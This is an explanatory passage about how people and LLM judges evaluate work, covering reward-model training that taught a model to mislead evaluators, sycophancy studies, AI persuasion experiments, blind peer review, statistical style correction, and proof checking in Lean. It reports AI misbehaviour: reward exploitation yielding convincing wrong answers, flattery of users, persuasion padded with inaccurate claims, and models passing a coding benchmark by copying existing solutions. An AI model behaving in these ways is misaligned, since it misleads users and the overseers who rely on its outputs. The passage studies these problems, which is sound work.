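In another run, Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as it had in their repeat of the original training, which by their definition meant that the model was no longer exploiting the reward. So the missing text wasn't the only cause of the original result, but nobody has tested whether the newer model or the new instructions made the difference. Flat accuracy is also consistent with the original claim that approval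 rises while correctness stays about the same. The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain models for the other reading setup or for programming.

The critics printed their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say the flawed rewards were part of the design because they wanted to find out what flawed supervision leads to. They consider the deception unintended because nobody prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long articles, and they say many developers with limited computing power also shorten texts.

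The reply is persuasive about intention but less persuasive about realism. A hurried rater can still look up one quotation, whereas the reward model couldn't look up anything. People in the earlier study that supplied some of the judgements hadn't seen the full passage either, but they had a tool that verified quotations. Chandna and colleagues also complain that the paper never mentions these restrictions. That isn't quite right. An appendix table lists what the reward models received, and the passage isn't on it, but few readers would notice.

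The human results hold despite the critique, because evaluators had the passage and still accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model. Training against a judge who can't check the facts can therefore produce arguments that mislead people who can check them, at least when they have only three minutes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled evaluators much less often.

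The claim that standard preference training has this effect is now much weaker. The repaired run suggests that training can improve correctness if the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. The criticisms weaken the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming reward came from two easy tests, so the result is better evidence about weak testing than about human ratings.

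### Sycophancy

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The best-known form is *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. In a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, five AI assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. In a set of human preference data, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Training against a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others, and the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so preference training isn't the only cause.

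In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

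Myra Cheng and colleagues reported later that year that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more, so a developer who trained on those ratings would make the model more sycophantic.

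Agreement is harder to correct for than length because the same sentence can flatter one user and contradict another. Nobody can measure sycophancy from the answer alone. Some agreement is also justified, since users are often right, and a model that never accepted a correction would be worse.

### Persuasion and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by asking 76,977 people in the UK for their opinions before and after conversations with 19 language models. Of the eight strategies they tried, telling a model to give facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to recast the argument in moral terms was less effective than that basic instruction.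 Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The methods that persuaded more also tended to lower accuracy. The researchers trained a reward model to predict changes of mind and used it to pick each reply from at least 12 candidates, without changing the language model. With open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Asking for facts reduced accuracy more. The newer of two versions of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise.

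The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make things up, its output contained more false claims but wasn't more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model runs out of well-established facts that support the position it is arguing for.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people who had training or money at stake. The table shows how much opinions shifted relative to a chat about an unrelated topic.

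| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limiting the AI systems to roughly human length and speed eliminated their advantage over the debaters and reduced their checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than people did, so a confident tone doesn't explain their advantage.

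The debaters moved towards the same cue after coaching, which showed them how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view and what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but they were not reliably more persuasive.

The people being persuaded were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Keeping the claims accurate is therefore up to whoever builds or instructs the system.

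Most of the effect was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence, but neither affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

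People who are persuaded by many claims aren't necessarily judging badly, because better evidence should change more minds. The number of claims may work as a shallow cue, as it did for the students who had no stake in the exam. But more claims also give a listener more to learn from and a better chance of hearing the one that matters to her. At the 2025 study's average accuracy of 81%, 37 claims include about 30 accurate ones and 12 include about 10. Someone who changes her mind more after hearing 30 accurate claims than after hearing 10 may be reasoning well.

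The councillor does need to allow for the facts being one-sided. If an advocate could have found 30 true facts for either flood scheme, she learns almost nothing about which is better from hearing 30 for the embankment. Checking each fact wouldn't reveal the problem, but hearing from an equally capable advocate for the culvert would, which is one argument for using debate to help judges.

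## Removing the effect of presentation from a judgement

Even if a capable advocate for the culvert told her what the embankment report left out, the councillor might still give that report extra credit for its maps and the well-known firm behind it. To prevent this, someone could hide those features before she reads the report. She could also test how much they sway her and correct for it afterwards, or judge in a different order.

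### Hiding the author

If a clerk removes the covers from both reports, the firms' names can't affect the verdict. Many journals do something similar with *double-blind review*, in which reviewers and authors don't know each other's names. In *single-blind review*, reviewers know the authors' names. The experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper showed that an author's name can matter a lot, but it used only one paper.

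The journal Functional Ecology ran a much larger trial on real submissions from 2019 to 2022. All authors submitted anonymous manuscripts, and the journal added a title page naming the authors to a randomly chosen half. *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) reports that papers got lower ratings on average when reviewers weren't told who wrote them, and that editors were less likely to invite a revision. Papers whose first authors lived in richer countries, or in countries with better average English, did much better than other papers when reviewers saw the names, but only about as well when the names were hidden. Hiding the names didn't change the differences between male and female authors.

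The advantage of papers from richer countries seems to have come from the names rather than the text. If those papers had been better in ways that reviewers could see, they should have kept their lead without the names. Reviewers may have used the names as evidence about things they couldn't see, such as how carefully the authors had collected their data, and the trial can't show whether they were right to do so.

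Letting authors choose whether to be anonymous probably wouldn't help much, because those from richer and English-speaking countries are the least likely to choose it. Hiding names from reviewers alone may not be enough either. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the trial and argue that editors showed bias even after allowing for reviewers' bias and the papers' quality. They propose hiding names from editors as well.

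Older trials were too small to estimate the effect of blinding precisely. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled them and estimated that blinding multiplied the odds of a reviewer recommending rejection by 0.77. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 1.50, so blinding could have done anything from cutting those odds by 61% to raising them by 50%. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that controlled trials are rare partly because journals don't usually let authors submit the same paper to two places at once.

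Blinding doesn't seem to discourage reviewers. *Peer reviewers' willingness to review, their recommendations and quality of reviews* reports that 67% of invitations led to a review before the Finnish Medical Journal adopted double-blind review, and 66% afterwards. Keeping authors anonymous is harder. Functional Ecology's *Single vs double-blind peer review* (2019) warned before the journal's trial that ecologists can often guess an author from the species or the field site. *Emerging trends in peer review* (2015) reports that the American Economic Association gave up double-blind review partly because of its cost and because reviewers could find the authors with a search engine.

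Blinding also does not remove cues in the text itself. In a student thesis on using LLMs to screen conference papers, Al Amodi reports that papers that give specific quantities have an advantage, whatever their scientific contribution, and points out that anonymity can't remove this advantage.

### Rewriting every entry in one form

One option is to put every entry into the same plain form before judging. Soumik recommends doing this for formatting when LLM judges compare models, but didn't test it. A program that strips out headings and bullet points leaves the words intact, so it can't improve a weak argument, though it can make a calculation harder to follow. Having a language model rewrite the entries would also even out their length, tone and vocabulary, but the model might change what they claim. It could turn a consultant's vague remark about checking his figures into a specific claim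 he never made, or drop a condition his forecast depends on.

*Judging a Review by its Cover* compared 674 human reviews of machine-learning papers with 4,044 rewrites by language models, which changed the wording but tried to keep every judgement. Three graduate students checked 50 of the pairs. In 94% of their assessments, both versions would have given the paper's author essentially the same feedback. Ji and colleagues' paraphrases of research ideas did slightly better, at 97.5%.

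If 6% of rewrites changed the substance, an employer with sixty applications would be judging three or four people on something they hadn't written. Rewriting would probably also help weak applicants more, because a vague application gives the model more to repair than a precise one. One safeguard is to shortlist from the rewritten versions and then go back to the originals.

### Testing a judge with matched pairs

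Whoever runs a judge, human or machine, can find out how much presentation affects it before deciding whether to correct anything. The test uses content-matched pairs:

1. Take a sample of real items and make a second version of each that changes only the presentation.
2. Have people check that the substance is the same, and drop the pairs where it isn't.
3. Have the judge assess both versions separately, keeping everything else the same.
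4. Repeat some of the original assessments with no change at all, to see how much verdicts vary by chance.

For a judge that gives scores, the result is the mean score shift:

mean score shift = average of (score of restyled version − score of original)

For a judge that picks winners, restyle one item in each comparison and calculate the flip rate:

flip rate = verdicts that change when only presentation changes ÷ all verdicts

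Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers, then compares them again with headings added to the first answer in each pair. Thirty verdicts switch to the answer with headings and ten switch away from it. The flip rate is (30 + 10) ÷ 200, or 20%, while the net movement towards headings is (30 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10 percentage points.

The repeated assessments matter because many judges are inconsistent. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the reasoning in peer reviews twice with the same prompt, and the label changed for 16% of the 76 reviews. A judge that inconsistent would produce most of the 20% flip rate by chance. The net movement is more informative, since chance flips should go in both directions and roughly cancel out. A newer version of the same model agreed with the older one on only 33% of 85 reviews, so developers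 need to repeat the test whenever they change the judge.

The researchers behind *Judging a Review by its Cover* ran a test like this on 29 scoring methods, each of which has an LLM rate peer reviews for some quality. They left out methods meant to measure style, so rewriting a review shouldn't have changed its score. These are some of the shifts with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| What the method rates | Scale | Mean score shift after rewriting |
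|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0–100 | +5.57 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0–5 | +0.38 |
| Fairness | 0–5 | +0.31 |
| Overall depth | 0–1 | +0.06 |
| Actionability | 0–1 | +0.001 |
| Analytical depth, compared with a human-written review | 1–10 | −1.19 |

Scores shifted reliably for 23 of the 29 methods. The test may have been too weak to detect a shift in the other six, so the researchers also tested whether each method's shift was small enough to ignore, defined as less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the score differences. Seven methods passed, including one whose shift was reliable but tiny. The methods that passed mostly measure concrete things, such as the number of criticisms or usable suggestions in a review. Scores for broad impressions, such as fairness and depth, shifted much more.

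The definition of "small enough" allows a larger average shift for methods whose scores vary more. The 4,044 pairs are also not fully independent, because each review has about six rewrites. And a rewrite that makes a criticism clearer may deserve a slightly higher score for constructiveness. None of this is likely to explain a shift of more than five points out of a hundred.

### Correcting for style statistically

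Once enough verdicts exist, a statistician can estimate how much style contributed to them and subtract it. For comparisons between the answers of two models, A and B, the usual equation is

log-odds of A beating B = (quality of A − quality of B) + b × (style difference)

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 0 when both sides are equally likely to win. Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which many rankings of language models use. The weight b measures how much a given difference in style, such as length, moves the verdict.

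The data can separate quality from style because neither model always writes the longer answer. Suppose A wins 69% of comparisons when its answer is one standard deviation longer than B's, and 50% when it is one standard deviation shorter. The log-odds of A winning are then 0.8 and 0. The quality difference is their midpoint, 0.4, and b, the effect of length, is half the gap between them, also 0.4. If the answers were the same length, A would win about 60% of the time.

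Suppose a model's answers average one standard deviation longer than its rival's, and it wins 64% of the time. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.64 ÷ 0.36), or 0.575. Subtracting the length effect, b × 1 = 0.4, leaves 0.175, which corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. Length therefore accounts for about 10 of the 14 percentage points by which the model's win rate exceeded 50%.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's style control both correct judgements for presentation. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of one reference model. The correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts, then sets its length term to zero. Chatbot Arena's correction estimates the effects of length and formatting together with the quality of all the models, then ranks the models by quality alone. These effects depend on who gave the verdicts, so a correction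 fitted to human votes may be wrong for an LLM judge.

### When the correction removes substance

This correction goes too far if better answers also tend to be better presented. The equation gives each model a single quality, but a model's answers vary. If its longer answers also tend to say more, voters will prefer them partly for what they say, and the equation will credit all of that to length:

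estimated b = reward for style itself + substance that comes with the style

In the example above, suppose voters reward an extra standard deviation of length by only 0.15, and the other 0.25 arises because longer answers contain more useful information. We should then subtract only 0.15 from 0.575, which leaves 0.425, a win rate of about 60%. Subtracting the full 0.4 gives 54%, which is too low. The votes look the same whether the reward for length itself is 0.15 or 0.4, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which correction is right.

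Chen and colleagues met this problem when they compared human and AI peer reviews. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the reasoning in each review from 1 to 5. The 101 reviews from an AI reviewing system scored about 0.65 points higher on average than 1,155 human ones, but they were also much longer. The researchers therefore fitted

score = constant + β₁ × (1 if AI wrote the review, otherwise 0) + β₂ × log(length) + a term for each conference

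The AI advantage, β₁, fell to 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31), so length and conference accounted for about three quarters of the gap. The regression can't distinguish padding from useful explanation. If the AI reviews are long because they are padded, 0.17 is the better figure, but if they are long because they explain each objection, some of the 0.48 points removed by the adjustment reflected good reasoning.

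The 0.17 is also more uncertain than its confidence interval indicates. The AI system wrote every review that didn't come from one of the three conferences, so a term for AI is redundant with the terms for each conference, and the data can't determine them all. The AI reviews also came from a public showcase, whose owners may have picked good ones, and those reviews covered different papers from the human reviews.

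Matched pairs can avoid this problem because both versions have the same substance, so any preference between them measures the reward for style alone. A developer could estimate b from such pairs and use it to correct the ordinary verdicts. In the example, that would give 0.15 rather than 0.4. The style differences within the pairs would have to resemble those between real answers, since judges might react differently to an exaggerated rewrite.

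Even the right correction for presentation can make a judge less accurate when she can see little of the substance. If well-presented reports are sounder on average and a councillor can't check the figures, presentation is some of the best evidence she has. In *SteerRM*, for example, suppressing formatting features made reward models less accurate when the right answer also looked better.

### Writing down the evidence first

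Many designers of LLM judges give them a list of criteria to keep them focused on substance, but a judge can form an overall impression and then score the criteria to match it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in that verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first. Most of the five also had correlations above 0.93 with each other, so they carried little separate information. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that a single factor explained 65% of the variation across nine criteria.

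Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, propose a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each text, and supports every note with a quotation. It may not give a verdict yet. The notes are then locked, so the judge can't change or add to them. Next it scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes. It ranks the texts by their total scores and justifies the ranking in one sentence that refers to the notes.

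Five small models judged pairs of summaries of the same document. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. Each model used three procedures: an immediate verdict with a short explanation, a verdict based on the four criteria, and Proof-Before-Preference. The table gives the range across the five models.

| | Immediate verdict | Criteria only | Proof-Before-Preference |
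|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards a summary after padding it | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards a summary after making it sound more confident | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Verdicts that changed after a correction to false source labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Paraphrases called a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |

Giving the judges criteria alone made them more susceptible to padding and confidence. A judge scoring completeness can credit padding as extra detail, and one scoring accuracy can mistake a firm tone for precision. The judge can then use the criteria to justify a preference that came from the style. In the padding test, 48% to 70% of explanations from judges with criteria used language that matched the cue, compared with 15% to 26% under Proof-Before-Preference.

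A judge that called every pair a tie would do even better than Proof-Before-Preference on the first three rows, because a tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases. In real work one item usually is better, and a judge that is reluctant to choose could miss it. The main results don't include a comparison with human verdicts, so they don't show whether these judges still recognised the better summary. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals, and they tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

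A further problem with the third row is that some judges may have taken the correction as a hint to change their answer. False labels alone barely moved the immediate verdicts towards the favoured summary, yet most of those verdicts changed once the judge learned that the labels had been wrong.

Locking the notes also can't make them fair, because a judge impressed by confident prose may copy out its most confident sentences as evidence. But someone else can check the quotations in the notes, which a bare score doesn't allow. The councillor could do the same by writing down each report's claims about rainfall, cost and past floods, with page numbers, before deciding which report she prefers.

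### Which corrections improved accuracy

Hardly any studies have compared these methods on the same judges. Soumik compared several that need only a change of prompt or an extra request. One gave the judge five criteria, another had it reason step by step before its verdict, and a third showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. A combined method used all three.

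The judges compared pairs of answers from two sets, MT-Bench and LLMBar. MT-Bench has ordinary pairs labelled with human preferences, and a judge's score is the share of its verdicts that match those preferences. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other has attractive surface features, as in the conflict case of the councillor's crossed test.

| Judge | MT-Bench: no correction | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: no correction | Step by step | Combined |
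|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combined method worked best for three of the judges on ordinary pairs, but it lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points for Llama, 8 for GPT-4o and 7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of this drop probably comes from ties, which are always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Ties are often fair verdicts on ordinary pairs, and people called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. Showing pairs in both orders, without the other changes, lowered all five judges' accuracy on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11 points. Adding only the criteria made little difference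 on MT-Bench but lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points.

Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice, since it didn't reduce any judge's score on either set. It also weakened the preference for markdown. On the scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is a constant preference, Claude's preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, though both still strongly favoured formatted answers.

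The combined method barely changed that preference. Claude's preference rose slightly, to 0.73, while its agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 points. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without relying less on formatting, so testing whether a correction has removed a bias requires measuring the bias itself.

Weakening the effect of one cue can also strengthen the effect of another. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's preference for longer answers that add no facts rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's rose from −0.12 to +0.06. A judge that reasons at length may find more to write about in a long answer. With only 50 pairs, Claude's smaller change could easily be due to chance.

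### Matching the presentation and varying the substance

The paraphrases and restyled answers in these tests show whether a judge ignores presentation, but not whether it recognises good work. Testing whether it recognises good work requires two texts with similar presentation and different substance.

In a small pilot, Chen and colleagues compared reviews that differed in substance but were similar in length and specificity. For each of 35 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified one concern that someone could prove right or wrong, then wrote two reviews of about 250 words. One review made this concern its main criticism, while the other made only minor requests in equally specific language. When the model scored the reasoning in the reviews, it gave the first kind the higher score in 33 of the 35 pairs. It labelled all of the first kind as analytical, but also 26% of the second kind.

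So a judge can do more than reward length and specific-sounding detail. But the same model wrote the reviews and scored them, and it may have recognised the kind of criticism it had been told to write. It also scored them without seeing the papers, and a review's text alone doesn't show whether a fault is real. A review with an invented serious fault in a sound paper would probably have scored just as well.

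## Checking the content directly

Checking a reviewer's criticism against the paper might take a minute if the reviewer points to a misquoted figure, but months if they suspect a gap in a long proof.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

Many useful kinds of work are easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 can take 23 trial divisions, one for each prime number up to 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Similarly, anyone can run a repaired program to test it, and a reader can use a page number to check a quotation.

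Other claims take as much work to check as to produce. If the embankment report says that no cheaper scheme would protect the same streets, the councillor can confirm this only by searching for cheaper schemes, which is what she is paying consultants to do. Refuting the claim could be much easier, since one cheaper scheme that works would be enough.

Checking can also take most of the effort now that results are cheap to produce. In October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results by an AI model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the computing cost of an average result at $100 to $1,000. Experts usually need months or years to accept a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

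A judge who can't check everything can estimate what each check is worth:

value of a check = chance that it changes the decision × what the better decision saves

Suppose a hydrologist would review both flood reports for £2,000. If there is a 5% chance that her review leads the councillor to switch to a scheme that saves £200,000 more, the review is worth £10,000. Recomputing a table that neither recommendation depends on is worth nothing, because the result can't change the choice.

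### Looking outside the document

Often the easiest check is to stop reading and find out who produced the document. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) observed 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated live websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site, and easily manipulated features, such as official-looking logos, often misled them. The fact-checkers scanned the page briefly, then opened new browser tabs to see what other sources had written about the organisation behind it, a practice Wineburg and McGrew call *lateral reading*. They also looked down the list of search results before choosing one, a habit known as click restraint.

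One task involved comparing the websites of two American organisations of paediatricians, the main professional body and a much smaller group that had broken away over adoption by same-sex couples. MiddleWeb's *Teach Students to Read Like Fact Checkers Do* reports that many historians judged the sites on features such as fonts and footnotes, and that several concluded the breakaway group was more reputable. Footnotes are a better cue in the scholarly work historians usually read, because editors and reviewers check it before publication. Nobody does that for an unfamiliar website, so the historians were giving footnotes a weight that suits scholarly work.

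Accounts of the study differ on speed. According to the researchers' abstract, the fact-checkers reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time, but Digital Promise, an education organisation, describes them as slower to conclude and more accurate. They may have spent less time on the original page and more on the search results. Either way, the checking took minutes. With only ten people in each professional group, the study is too small to show precisely how much the method helps.

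Checking outside sources can also catch errors that a close reading would miss. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, corrected him. "Open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Someone who checked every line of those solutions would have found them correct and still believed the false claim that they were new.

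Lateral reading mostly tests the source, so it can't separate a good firm's bad report from its good ones. It is also little help with the councillor's two unknown engineers, because nobody may have written about them. And if several websites agree, they may all have copied one press release, so that their agreement adds as little evidence as Goldman's disciples repeating their guru.

### Random spot checks

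A spot check tests a few of a document's claims in full. If 20% of a report's references don't support the claims attached to them, checking five at random gives a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one of them. Checking ten raises the chance to 89%.

| References that fail | Chance of finding one with 5 checks | With 10 checks | With 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
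| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

These figures assume a long list of references. With a short list, the chances of catching a bad one are slightly better, because each sound reference the judge rules out leaves a larger share of bad ones among those left to check.

The author must not choose which references are checked. If 8 of a report's 40 references are bad, the author can offer any five of the other 32, and the check will pass every time. Checking the first five is also risky, since an author who expects readers to give up early will take more care at the start. The judge should pick the references at random herself, after the author has handed in the work. She can also look up references that seem suspicious, but she can't learn much about the rest from these.

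Finding one bad reference in ten checks is weak evidence that a report is careless. Suppose 5% of references fail in a careful report and 20% fail in a careless one. The chance of exactly one failure in ten checks is 32% for the careful report and 27% for the careless one. Finding no failures is 5.6 times as likely with the careful report, and finding three is 19 times as likely with the careless one. Even ten passes don't prove that a report is sound, because a report with a quarter of its references bad would still pass all ten checks about 6% of the time.

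Random sampling is also poor at finding a single fatal error. If the embankment report's conclusion depends on one reference out of 40, ten random checks have a 25% chance of including it. The councillor should therefore also identify the few claims the recommendation depends on and check all of them.

### Tests against the world

Some claims can be tested without judging the argument for them. The councillor could give both consultants the rainfall from a past storm, ask which streets their models would have flooded, and compare the answers with the council's records. She would need a storm that neither firm had used to build its model, since a model can match data it was adjusted to fit. Even then, one storm may not resemble the flood she is worried about.

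Replication tests whether a finding appears again when someone else repeats the study. It ended the claim that hard-to-read fonts make people reason better. Replication can cost as much as the original study, and a failed attempt may mean only that the second study was too small. Employers can run a similar check by giving applicants a short trial of the actual job, known as a work sample. In a 2022 review of hiring research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that work sample results correlate at about 0.33 with later job performance. That makes them useful but far from decisive, partly because a few hours of work can show only some of what a job involves.

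Even running the code, which seems the most reliable of these checks, can give the wrong result, because the tests that programmers write can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model's repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected working solutions.

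OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole set. But the audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of all 500. The best score had risen to 80.9%, leaving 19.1% unsolved. Some models may have passed some of the faulty tests, so the faulty problems and the unsolved ones don't match exactly, but faulty tests probably accounted for much of the remaining gap.

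OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. Models could also pass that benchmark without solving the tasks, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. The two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also accepted many wrong programs. Before relying on a test, a judge can try it on a few pieces of work she knows are right and a few she knows are wrong.

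### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a program can check every step of an argument. The best-known one is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions called axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal theorem follows from those axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or how clumsily.

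This holds only if the author hasn't added a convenient axiom or used the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing proof for now. A careful checker rules out both. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, describes checks that permit only three standard axioms. They build the theorem from a stored copy, so that nobody can submit a proof of an easier one instead. Each check runs in a fresh environment with no network access.

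Such checks can take little effort once a proof has been translated into Lean, and the translation itself is starting to take less. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. Its model found the proof in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

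The kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means what the author intended. For example, Lean's ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that subtracts them can have an unintended meaning. Expert reviewers can miss such mistakes too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated the main statements of 50 papers by hand and reviewed them. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another 7, the audits found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false.

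AI translators make the same kind of mistake. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 494 statements from 20 research papers into Lean and proved all of them. Four experts compared the results with the papers and found that 21 statements (4.3%) had changed in meaning. They may have missed others, since the 11 faulty translations in the other study had already passed human review.

The audit is usually much shorter than the proof, because a reader needs to check only the theorem and the definitions it uses. In one example from *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a project's main theorem depended on 227 pieces of Lean code, and a selection tool picked out 14 for a person to review. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) automates some of this work by having a language model compare a paper's statement of a theorem with the Lean version, although this again relies on a judge that can be wrong.

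A failed check doesn't prove an error either. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean failures to label the steps of written proofs as right or wrong. Of 47 proofs labelled as wrong, a separate judge found a mistake in only 27. Many correct steps fail in Lean for technical reasons, such as applying a rule in a form the program doesn't accept.

Formal checking can still find real errors in published work. *KAPPA* (2026), which combines Lean with AI agents, recorded problems in eight of twelve results from one statistics paper, although the answer key listed only one. The researchers checked all of them by hand. Some were small, such as a missing assumption in a theorem, and a human reader might fill such gaps without noticing.

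### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of these methods so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. Leech and colleagues count 372 problems, out of roughly 4,000 OpenAI had given the model, and report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. About 216 therefore lack one. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the collection as raw research data and accepts that results without a Lean proof may contain errors.

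Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's statement that an internal audit found the problem, while Infobae credits outside experts. A mistake can spread between manuscripts because some build on others. For instance, the claimed solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

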